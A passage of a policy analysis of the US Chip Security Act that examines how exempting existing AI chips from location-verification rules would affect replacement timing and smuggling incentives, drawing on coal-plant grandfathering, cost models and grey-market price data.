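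In June 2026 Huizenga offered a longer version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. It keeps the same triggers but gives the department a year instead of 180 days. It also loosens the requirement, so that a mechanism need only make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". That term covers any country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any other country the Commerce Secretary adds. Timed signals would qualify, but so would periodic audits, or periodic statements from a US-headquartered company that it can account for all its chips.

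The department would have a lot of freedom to decide how strict to be. The requirement would apply only as far as it was consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress. The Secretary could also waive it after finding, among other things, that it unduly burdened American competitiveness and that foreign companies were selling enough chips outside the rule. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version was probably a little stricter, since it applied "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors came.

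Under the amendment, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary" to take several steps, including requiring a kill switch, requiring location verification that needs physical changes to a chip, and applying the rule to chips in the United States. This wording doesn't prohibit those steps, so a Secretary with authority under another law could still try to take them. But without an instruction from Congress, and with the industry opposed, the department probably wouldn't require hardware changes.

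### Where the bill stands

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law, but congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The House approved its version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). That month, congressional sources expected the Senate's main package of amendments to include the chip bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office.

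Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle in the negotiations. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he signalled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal reports that nobody else needed to approve them and that the combined text was due within days. Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than 50 years, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the text.

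The final wording could differ from Huizenga's amendment. Faisal describes the measure as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests the negotiators have kept the choice of methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", which would not require tags on chips that had already left.

### Which chips escape

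Neither version explicitly exempts chips already sold, but a chip that keeps the same location, user and use never meets any of the triggers, so it is exempt in practice. The table gives the most natural reading of Huizenga's amendment, though the department's regulations or a court could settle some points differently.

| Where the chip is when the rule takes effect | Does it need location verification? | What would change that |
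|---|---|---|
| In a foreign data center | No | A new user, a new use or a move to another country |
| In the United States | No | Export |
| Already in China illegally | Not until it next changes hands, and then only on paper | Very little, unless officials find it |
| Still to be exported, even if already sold | Yes, at export | A waiver |

Exempting chips already sold makes little difference to those that smugglers have already taken to China. If one Chinese company sold such a chip to another, the rule would apply because that would be a transfer within a foreign country. But the seller would already be breaking US export law and would have no reason to obey one more requirement. The exemption matters more for old chips that are still with their approved owners, because someone could smuggle those later and no mechanism would reveal it.

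The amendment's requirement probably does not cover chips already abroad. It applies to any chip "that is exported", which could be read to include every American chip abroad, since each was exported at some point. But another part of the amendment lets officials check a chip that "has been exported", so the drafters evidently knew how to refer to past exports when they meant to. The 2025 bill leaves even less room for the broader reading, because it requires verification before the export.

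What counts as a transfer is much less clear. A data center might rent its chips to a new customer, or another company might buy the firm that owns the data center. The chips stay in the same racks in both cases, and neither version of the bill settles whether their end user has changed. Cloud companies take on new customers all the time, so a broad reading would soon bring many of their old chips under the rule. A narrow reading could leave those chips exempt until their owners sold or scrapped them.

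Repairs might also trigger the rule. If an owner in Malaysia sent a faulty chip to Taiwan, that would probably be a re-export, and sending it back would be another. Some owners might then leave faulty chips unrepaired or look for a local workshop, much as owners of exempt coal plants put off upgrades. The department could avoid this by exempting repairs.

### Powers over chips already abroad

AI chips already sold when the rule takes effect would still be subject to some oversight. Both versions allow, but do not require, the Commerce Department to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and to keep a record of each chip's location and user. If a chip had no way to report its location, officials would need to send inspectors or ask whoever sold it.

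The two versions differ in who would have to give officials information. Under Huizenga's 2025 bill, the department could demand it from anyone who had received an export licence. The 2026 amendment covers more people, including designers, manufacturers and distributors, but only in connection with a chip "being exported". Read strictly, the amendment would let officials check on an old chip but not let them require its seller to help.

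The amendment is also weaker on reporting. The 2025 bill would require licence holders to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. This duty would apply to anyone who "has received" a licence, whether or not the chip had location verification, so it could cover chips exported years earlier. Huizenga's amendment replaces it with a reporting rule that is optional for the department. Under that rule, exporters would have to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, so the rule would not cover chips without a mechanism.

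Later rules could create more groups of exempt chips, just as coal boilers of different ages came under different rules. Under the amendment, the department must study stronger mechanisms within two years and may require them up to two years after that, but only when a chip is exported or transferred. If the bill became law in January 2027, the first rule could arrive as late as January 2028 and the stronger one as late as January 2031. A chip exported between those dates could keep the older mechanism until it was exported or transferred again.

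Commerce has already shown that it can regulate existing data centers by setting a deadline. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting advanced chips abroad. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a foreign data center now needs a US licence if it supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to comply. Revesz and Lienke wanted a similar grace period for coal plants, but one lasting years.

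### How many chips the exemption would cover

No government or company publishes a full count of the AI chips in use, and Nvidia has not given a total even for its own. In a May 2026 blog post, Nvidia mentioned running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service alone, so the total must be much larger. Nvidia sells millions of data center chips a year, and companies such as Google, Amazon and AMD design their own. Based on the scale of sales, a plausible guess is 10 million to 40 million American-designed AI chips in use worldwide at the end of 2026. The true number depends on how many older chips owners have already scrapped, and on whether a package containing two processors counts as one chip or two.

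Estimates of smuggled chips are even less certain. Transformer cites a 2025 Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. If each chip cost $30,000 to $50,000, including its share of the server, that is about 20,000 to 33,000 chips, or 80,000 to 130,000 a year at the same rate. But the investigation covered a single period, demand for smuggled chips rises and falls with export policy, and reporters can't count shipments that nobody has noticed. A total of 50,000 to 500,000 chips seems possible. Even 500,000 would be at most 5 percent of the installed base, but a single shipment of 10,000 GPUs could fill a sizeable data center.

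The number of exempt chips abroad would keep growing until the rule took effect. Suppose, for illustration, that exports doubled every year and nobody scrapped any chips, so that the number of chips abroad also doubled every year. A one-year wait between the law and the rule would then double the number of exempt chips, while the 180-day wait in the 2025 bill would raise it by about 40 percent. Exempt chips would make up half of all chips abroad one year after the rule took effect, a quarter after two years and an eighth after three. Exempt coal plants lost their share much more slowly, because utilities almost stopped building new coal plants.

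As the number of chips grows, the exempt share would not shrink in the same way inside the United States, because new chips there would be exempt too. Any of them could later be smuggled abroad without the location verification that a legal exporter would have to add.

Buyers could also rush to import chips before the final rule. Under Huizenga's amendment, the department would publish a draft within 270 days and the final rule within a year, so buyers who disliked the draft could have about three months to stock up. Setting the cut-off at the date of the draft, as the Clean Air Act does, would leave them less time. The choice of date matters more for chips, which a supplier can ship in days, than for power plants.

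### Whether an update could add tracking to old chips

One argument for sparing old coal plants was the extra cost of retrofitting a scrubber. With chips, the equivalent question is whether a software or firmware update can do the job. (Firmware is the basic software stored on a device that controls how it works.)

Researchers think that a firmware update could cheaply add location checks to chips already sold. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that the update might cost less than $1 million to roll out and take as little as six months, according to Transformer. Timed signals would also need 100 to 500 new servers near the world's main data centers, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year. That is about 0.04 percent of the price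 of a $30,000 chip, compared with about 25 percent for the controls at Hsu's coal plant. The chip figures leave out what owners would spend on installing the update and checking that it was safe, but these costs would have to be enormous to bring the share up to 25 percent.

James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, points out that Nvidia's documents show the processors already contain the encryption key needed for tracking. Researchers have also used ordinary rented cloud servers to demonstrate timed signals on Nvidia's H100, which was on sale long before anyone proposed the Chip Security Act.

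In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill's tracking requirements were "burdensome" and could cost too much without achieving their goals. They asked for a full review of technical feasibility first. Huizenga's 2026 amendment would partly meet this request by requiring the department to assess feasibility and cost before writing the rule.

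Nvidia has moved a long way from its position in August 2025, when it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Checking a chip's location with timed signals requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. That December, Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centers, but stressed that it was optional and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, can still show operators where their GPUs are, as TechSpot reported. It can do this because it runs on the computer that holds the chips and sends data from there.

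According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Foster that the tracking in the bill was technically doable. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, and the bill mainly concerns chips that haven't left the country, so the report doesn't settle whether older chips can be tracked. But it weakens the industry's argument that nobody knew whether tracking would work.

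Then, on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia described this as part of a wider expansion of its export compliance. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, which would be 1 percent or less of the installed base by the estimate above.

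Nvidia's location software does less on older chips. According to Nvidia, the software runs on its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Attestation, in which the chip cryptographically proves its identity and that nobody has altered its firmware, works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An owner of Hopper chips can therefore report where they are, but the software can't prove that the report is genuine. This may be a limit of Nvidia's software rather than of the chips, because the researchers' demonstration relied on the ability of the H100, a Hopper chip, to prove its identity. Nvidia doesn't list the A100, an older chip that US export controls also cover, among those the software supports.

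Audits and signed statements work for chips of any age, and Huizenga's amendment accepts both. Even the owner of an A100 could comply if an inspector visited once a year. So technical limits can't justify exempting every old chip, though the cost of inspections might justify exempting small owners.

Nobody who holds a smuggled chip will volunteer to install an update, and the update is harder to enforce than a scrubber. An inspector can see whether a power plant has a scrubber, but can't visit a chip whose location is unknown. Nvidia does have some influence over customers who want to buy more of its products. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Nvidia hasn't announced which generations its new requirement covers or when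 it starts, according to Voltgrid News. If the requirement applied to a customer's whole fleet, it could cover many of the old chips that the Chip Security Act would leave out.

Updating only the chips of cooperative owners would still help officials find smuggled ones. Suppose exporters have sold a million chips abroad and smugglers have taken 30,000 of them. A chip picked at random from the sales records would have a 3 percent chance of being smuggled. If 950,000 chips then confirmed their locations, only 50,000 would be left to investigate. Some of those would be broken or switched off, but 60 percent would be smuggled. Under an exemption, most of the 950,000 would not confirm their locations either, and officials could not tell them from the smuggled chips.

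## Whether exempt chips would stay in use longer

If chips work like coal plants, foreign companies would keep old AI chips longer because new ones came with location verification. Nobody seems to have published or tested this argument. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the official cost estimate for the House bill, doesn't mention it. What follows is therefore inference, based on applying the replacement model for power plants to chip data that others collected for other reasons.

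The argument needs four premises:

1. The rule makes new chips meaningfully more expensive to own than old ones.
2. Old chips are close substitutes for new ones.
3. Old chips can physically last.
4. Owners cannot cheaply bring old chips into compliance.

Old chips seem to last, and they can do some of the same work as new ones. But tracking looks so cheap that requiring it only on new chips would delay replacement by just days for most owners. Owners who want to keep their chips' locations secret could wait much longer to replace them.

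### What tracking adds to the cost of a new chip

Based on figures that Transformer reported, tracking would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year if a million chips shared the servers needed for timed signals. Over five years, that comes to about $63, or 0.2 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or under $1 per chip across a million chips.

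Inspections could cost small owners more per chip. If a visit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), a data center with 10,000 chips would pay $2 per chip, while a company with 50 chips would pay $400. Five yearly visits would cost the small company $2,000 per chip, almost 7 percent of the chip's price, so it would have good reason to choose timed signals instead.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the Commerce Department to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It doesn't estimate what exporters would spend on tracking, because it doesn't count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate on business. Its finding that private costs would stay below $214 million a year covers only companies that must answer the department's requests for information.

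The office also expects Commerce to deny more licences under the bill. A buyer who can't get new chips has to keep the old ones, and a rule that held up a shipment by a month could delay replacement by a month. That would affect replacement much more than the cost of the tracking itself would. Supporters of the bill expect the opposite because they think tracking would let the government approve exports faster, but neither side has evidence yet.

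### How long a given cost would delay replacement

The owner of a power plant replaces it once running it costs more than building and running a new one. Chips reach that point mainly because computing on new chips keeps getting cheaper, while an old chip costs about the same to run each year.

Let *c* be the running cost of the old chip per unit of computing, *F* the full cost on a new chip today, and *g* the fraction by which *F* falls each year. The owner replaces the old chip after *t* years, when:

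F × (1 − g)^t = c

If tracking raises the cost of new chips by a fraction *f*, then *F* becomes *F*(1 + *f*), and replacement comes later by:

delay = ln(1 + f) / −ln(1 − g)

Both *F* and *c* cancel, so the delay doesn't depend on how good the old chip is. Suppose a unit of computing costs $1.00 on a new chip and 40 cents on the old one, and the cost on new chips falls 30 percent a year. Without tracking, the owner replaces the old chip after 2.57 years. If tracking adds 1 percent to the cost on new chips, the owner waits 2.60 years, about ten days longer. If it adds 25 percent, similar to a scrubber's share of the construction cost of Hsu's coal plant, the owner waits 3.19 years, about seven and a half months longer.

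The assumption of 30 percent a year is close to the recent trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The cost of a given amount of performance therefore fell by about 33 percent a year, with a plausible range of 26 to 40 percent. Without adjusting for inflation, it fell by 31 percent.

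Growth varied widely around that average, however. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The table shows how much the growth rate matters.

| Yearly fall in the cost of computing on new chips | Delay if tracking adds 0.2% | Delay if it adds 1% | Delay if it adds 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (2023 to mid-2024) | 13 days | 2 months | 3.8 years |
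| 30% (the assumption above) | 2 days | 10 days | 7.5 months |
| 33% (average for 2023–2025) | 2 days | 9 days | 6.7 months |
| 50% (mid-2024 to the end of 2025) | 1 day | 5 days | 3.9 months |

If chips stopped improving, a large compliance cost on new chips could keep old ones in use for years, as the scrubber requirement may have done with old coal plants. Even then, a cost of 0.2 percent would make very little difference.

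The 25 percent column somewhat overstates the delay that a cost comparable to a scrubber's would cause. A scrubber adds 25 percent to a plant's construction cost, but the formula applies the increase to the full cost of computing, including electricity and the building. If buying the hardware makes up two-thirds of that full cost, a 25 percent increase in the purchase price would delay replacement by about five months.

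Epoch AI's figures are also limited because they use purchase prices and the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, and they stop at the end of 2025. Rents have risen in 2026, so the cost of computing may have stopped falling for now, at least for companies that rent.

### Whether an old chip can do a new chip's work

Whether exempt chips would stay in use longer depends on the work they do. Companies that train the largest models stop using old chips for that training fairly quickly. Epoch AI looked at when each chip design was last used to train a frontier model, defined as one of the ten largest by training compute at publication. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years.

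After that, owners can use the chips for smaller training runs or for inference, which means running trained models. The evidence here is mixed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running a large Chinese model on a Blackwell system, the GB200, and on the older H100. When each user receives 54 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, a million tokens cost 8.2 cents on the GB200 and 59 cents on the H100. At 100 tokens a second, they cost 11 cents on the GB200 and $2.18 on the H100.

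These costs include the purchase price, which the owner of an old H100 has already paid. Even without it, the H100 might be more expensive than the GB200 for this task. SemiAnalysis puts the H100's full cost at $1.17 an hour. To match the GB200, it would have to cost no more than about 16 cents an hour at the slower speed and 6 cents at the faster one. An H100 uses roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone would cost about 10 cents an hour. That is over the limit at the faster speed, and at the slower speed it leaves about 6 cents an hour for space, staff and repairs.

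The gap is even wider for the newer GB300. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* reports that the GB300 produces 15 to 49 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100, but that the cost figures for some setups are not directly comparable.

Old chips do much better on some other models. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* studied gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. Using September 2026 rents and assuming that the chips were always busy, Ornn estimated that a million output tokens cost 12 cents on an A100 (released in 2020), 15 cents on a B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 27 cents on an H100. For an older model that uses its whole network for each token, the estimates were 28 cents on the A100 and 16 cents on the B200.

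Ornn sells data on chip prices, and its A100 and H100 results for gpt-oss-120b come from different software setups. Using rents is also somewhat circular, because an A100 rents for less since it is slow, and the low rent makes its tokens look cheap. The comparison shows that customers can get good value from an A100 at the current price, but not that it is technically as good as a newer chip.

Rents suggest that many customers don't need the newest chips or can't get them. In early September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200 for $6.75, according to Ornn data reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). SemiAnalysis' figures imply that each GB200 chip does about 11 times as much work per hour as an H100 when running DeepSeek R1 at the slower speed. Nobody running that model at that speed would rent an H100 for half the price of a Blackwell chip if Blackwell chips were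 freely available.

### How long chips last

Operators publish little about how often their chips fail, but companies still earn money from old ones. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. When an earlier contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price.

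The article presents the 2029 contract as proof that a chip can make money nine years after its launch, but the individual chips may be much younger. Nvidia was still selling A100s at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI's sales data, and one sold then would be only about six years old in 2029. Nvidia's finance chief has said that A100s sold about six years ago still run at full utilization, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in that claim. In 2024, an unnamed Google architect put the service life of data center GPUs at only one to three years. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years when it estimates how many chips are in use.

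Much of the public argument about chip lifetimes is about accounting. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argues that this is too long and will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. A $30,000 chip costs its owner $10,000 a year on paper if the cost is spread over three years, and $5,000 a year if it is spread over six. The choice of period changes reported profits but not how long the chip works or what it can earn. An owner deciding whether to replace a chip should ignore its accounting value, although managers may be reluctant to scrap a chip whose accounting value is still high.

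Physical wear would rarely prevent delays of the length calculated above. Even if 10 percent of chips failed each year, only about 6 percent would fail during an extra seven and a half months. Chips last long enough to make an old-plant effect possible, but they would have to last far longer to produce one as large as that of coal plants, whose boilers can run for 50 years.

### Shortages

A shortage of new chips keeps old ones in use whether or not a rule exempts them. Leaders at most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can buy, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Specialized memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Epoch AI found that four chip designers took more than 90 percent of the world's supply of that memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

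In these conditions, companies add new chips without removing old ones. *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026) reports that data centers are moving their old GPUs to inference and using the new ones for heavier work. Ornn found that the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 percent between March and September 2026, even as the number on offer grew 13 percent. A100 rents rose 20 percent over the same months.

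Few prices for second-hand chips are public, so rents are the best available guide to what old chips are worth. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that H100 rents rose by nearly 60 percent in the year to November. It says tight credit may be part of the reason, perhaps because companies that can't borrow to buy chips have to rent them. Rent estimates vary a lot. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for completed deals in mid-October, but $3.53 for advertised offers.

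New chips have also become more expensive to rent. By 28 November the B200 cost $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is well above Ornn's September figure, though the two may use different methods. However, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of supply, so the shortage may not last.

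While rents are this high, very few owners are close to retiring an H100. If the chip costs 30 cents an hour to run, its rent would have to fall by almost 90 percent from $2.74 an hour before the owner did better by switching it off. That would take about six years if rents fell by 30 percent a year. A small charge on new chips can only change the decisions of owners who are already near that point.

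### Limits on power and space

If a data center is full, however, the owner has to remove old chips to install new ones, and every old chip takes up power that a better one could use. Epoch AI says the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier, an improvement of about 32 percent a year. The gain on real work can be larger. DataCenterNews reports a Signal65 analysis, cited by Nvidia, in which the GB200 produced more than ten times as many tokens per watt as Hopper chips such as the H100.

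Here is a rough comparison using September's rents:

| | H100 already installed | New B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Cost per hour | $0.30 (running cost only, assumed) | $1.86 (full cost) |
| Power used by the chip | 0.7 kilowatts | 1 kilowatt |
| Profit per hour for each kilowatt | $4.26 | $4.89 |

The $1.86 is SemiAnalysis' estimate of what a GB200 chip costs a very large buyer, used here in place of a figure for the similar B200. At these figures, replacing the H100 earns an extra 63 cents an hour per kilowatt. Adding 1 percent to the new chip's cost would reduce that gain by about 2 cents, and adding 25 percent would reduce it by about 47 cents. So even a compliance cost as large as a scrubber's would not quite stop this owner from replacing the chip.

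Smaller companies pay more for chips, and a company whose full cost was above about $2.50 an hour would do better to keep its H100s even without a tracking rule. Some buildings also can't power or cool the newest systems, so their owners have nothing better to install, and limits on power don't always favour replacement. Tom's Hardware gives power constraints and old infrastructure as reasons why old GPUs stay profitable.

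### Whether owners could simply update their old chips

The exemption saves an owner only the cost of bringing the old chip into compliance. For many chips, compliance would require a cheap firmware update, though FAI, a group that supports the Chip Security Act, accepts that firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be.

If the update costs $63 over five years, applying the rule to old chips would give their owners almost no reason to retire them early. An exemption therefore wouldn't keep those chips in use much longer than a uniform rule would. It would also be hard to justify, since it would save owners so little.

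Under the bill, a foreign owner would have to install a location verification update before selling an old chip. If the update were expensive, owners might keep chips that another company could use better, just as owners of old coal plants kept their boilers to preserve their exempt status. But it costs only a few dollars a chip, so most owners would install it and sell.

This could change if Commerce later required stronger mechanisms. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook warns that some methods of enforcing the rules may need years of research before they are secure. If a future rule required a security component that couldn't be added to old chips, their owners could not comply, and exempt status would be worth more. The effect on replacement would still depend on how much the component added to the price of a new chip. An extra $500 on a $30,000 chip would delay replacement by about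 17 days.

### Owners who do not want to be tracked

For some owners, money matters less than security, privacy or US control. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a tracking mandate would raise doubts about privacy and make the US government appear to be tightening its control over American AI technology. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location verification would create vulnerabilities that hackers could exploit. Both are opponents of the bill, and the timed signals used to verify location reveal much less than these arguments imply. But a foreign bank or defence ministry might take the arguments seriously and prefer an older chip that reports nothing.

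The same formula works for these owners if *f* includes whatever they would pay to avoid being tracked. With the cost of computing falling 30 percent a year, the delays are:

| What avoiding tracking is worth to the owner, as a share of the cost of computing on a new chip | Delay in replacement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months |
| 50% | 14 months |
| 100% | 23 months |
| 500% | 5 years |

These delays are far longer than the cost of tracking alone would cause. But an owner who would pay double to avoid being tracked would still wait less than two extra years, because the old chip falls behind newer ones so quickly. The owner would wait five years only if they valued secrecy at about five times the cost of the computing.

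The formula does not apply to owners who would never accept a tracked chip. A company that meant to send its chips to China, for example, has no use for one that reports its location. It would keep its old chips until they failed or it found untracked replacements, such as smuggled Nvidia chips or Chinese ones. An exemption lets it hold the old chips legally in the meantime.

People who already hold smuggled chips in China would ignore a uniform rule, so the exemption barely affects how long they use those chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is more than the 50,000 to 500,000 chips suggested earlier, although a newer chip can count as several H100s, so the number of physical chips could be lower. If tracking made new chips harder to smuggle, these owners would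 probably run their old ones longer, but the exemption would not be the cause.

The exemption would therefore matter most for chips that are legally abroad. Of the world's AI computing power since 2022, 72 percent has ended up in the United States, where the rule would not apply, and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's list of recent work, *AI chips*. Roughly 18 percent is in other countries, and most of that probably belongs to companies that would accept tracking with little objection.

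Their old chips would also make up a smaller share of computing capacity each year. Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a recent year, according to the same page. If capacity outside the United States kept growing at that rate, the chips exempt on the first day would provide 38 percent of that capacity after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three, even if nobody retired any.

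Once a rule was in force, researchers could test for an old-plant effect by comparing foreign owners with American owners, who would face no tracking requirement on new chips. If foreign owners began keeping their H100s longer than American owners did, and had not done so before, the rule might be the cause. The study would have to account for shortages and export limits, which also make new chips harder to get abroad. A delay of ten days would be too small to detect. A gap of several months would suggest that tracking cost much more than expected or that many owners disliked it for other reasons.

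## Whether the exemption would make untracked chips more valuable

An exemption from tracking saves an ordinary owner at most about $63 per chip over five years, so few buyers would pay noticeably more for an old chip because of it. A buyer who has to hide where a chip is, such as a smuggler supplying China, might pay thousands of dollars more for one that can't report its location. That buyer cares about how much money they would lose if officials found the chip, and that loss has almost nothing to do with the cost of tracking.

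Whoever bought an exempt coal plant had to run it where it stood, and the exemption was worth no more than the cost of the pollution controls it avoided. But the buyer of an exempt chip can ship it elsewhere. Moving the chip would legally end its exemption under the Chip Security Act, but a smuggler would ignore that, and the chip would still have no way to report its location.

*A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes a seller that claimed to have servers ready to ship to Russia. The B300 is one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. In *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), a vendor in Shenzhen said he sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians too.

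### What a smuggler would pay to avoid tracking

Suppose a chip sells lawfully outside China for L, and getting it to a Chinese buyer costs s, which includes bribes and a reward for risking arrest. If smugglers compete with each other, the price in China settles near:

P = L + s

Tracking adds a further cost, k, because the smuggler has to fake the chip's location or accept a higher chance of getting caught. As long as smugglers still need some tracked chips to meet demand, the price in China rises to:

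P = L + s + k

A smuggler who finds an untracked chip avoids k, and can therefore pay up to L + k for it. If L is $70,000, s is $60,000 and k is $20,000, the price in China rises from $130,000 to $150,000, and an untracked chip abroad is worth $90,000 to a smuggler. That is $20,000 above its lawful price, or more than 300 times what the exemption saves an ordinary owner. (L and s roughly match prices in April 2026, but k is invented.)

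The premium would be much smaller if smugglers could easily get untracked chips. If owners of old chips offered smugglers as many as they wanted, nobody would need to smuggle a tracked chip, and the price in China would stay at $130,000. There may be 2 million to 7 million AI chips outside the United States and China, if the number of chips is roughly in line with computing power. Smugglers move far fewer than that in a year. But most of those chips probably belong to companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia and would not risk selling to a smuggler. Untracked chips would also get older every year, so a smuggler whose customer wanted the newest model would have to smuggle a tracked one.

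It is hard to say how large k would be. Faking a location looks difficult. In Mulligan (2025), *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says that the secret key is on the chip and is very hard to remove. Delaying the replies only makes the chip look as if it could be farther away, which is itself suspicious. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) adds that anyone supplying a large data center would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

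A smuggler could also just disconnect the chips so that they stop reporting. Smugglers' shell companies often disappear after a delivery anyway, so an alert that officials follow up months later would do them little harm. In that case k would be small, and so would the premium on untracked chips. A large premium would be a sign that tracking was working. Huizenga's amendment would help estimate k, because it would require the Commerce Department to report within two years what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale.

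### What restricted chips sell for in China

Because of export bans, restricted chips already sell at a premium in China's grey market, where traders operate outside Nvidia's authorised channels. The best-documented prices are for servers that hold eight B300s. Pan, Mo and Chen of Reuters reported the prices for late 2025 and April 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Trade wars*, which summarises a Financial Times report, gives the June price, and Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) gives the November price.

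| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | US price | Chinese price as a multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1.02 million) | $550,000 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan (more than $1.1 million) | $550,000 in April | More than 2 |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Roughly $570,000 to $680,000, implied by the multiple | 5 to 6 |

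The premium was therefore about $59,000 per chip in April and as much as $350,000 in November. The November figure is based on the top of sellers' asking range, so typical sale prices may have been much lower. Most of the other prices come from traders and industry insiders who had no reason to keep records.

Prices of older chips are more relevant to the exemption. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled by June, to as much as $82,000, or about $10,000 a chip if each server held eight. Buyers turned to old hardware, and even to gaming GPUs, as the supply of newer chips dried up. They would probably do the same if tracking made new chips harder to smuggle.

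Some of the demand for A100s comes from the Chinese state. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract for four A100s at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026, and the United States has restricted exports of the A100 to China since October 2022.

However, a ban does not always create a premium. In 2024, Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Chinese companies had bought large numbers of chips before the ban took effect, which may have kept rental prices down.

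In April 2026, renting a B300 in China still did not seem to cost anything like twice as much as elsewhere, even though buying one did. Pan and colleagues' highest figure was 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server on a one-year contract, or about $4.80 per chip per hour. Ornn's September figure for the slightly older B200, outside China, was $6.75. The comparison is loose because rents rose during the year.

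### How many chips smugglers move

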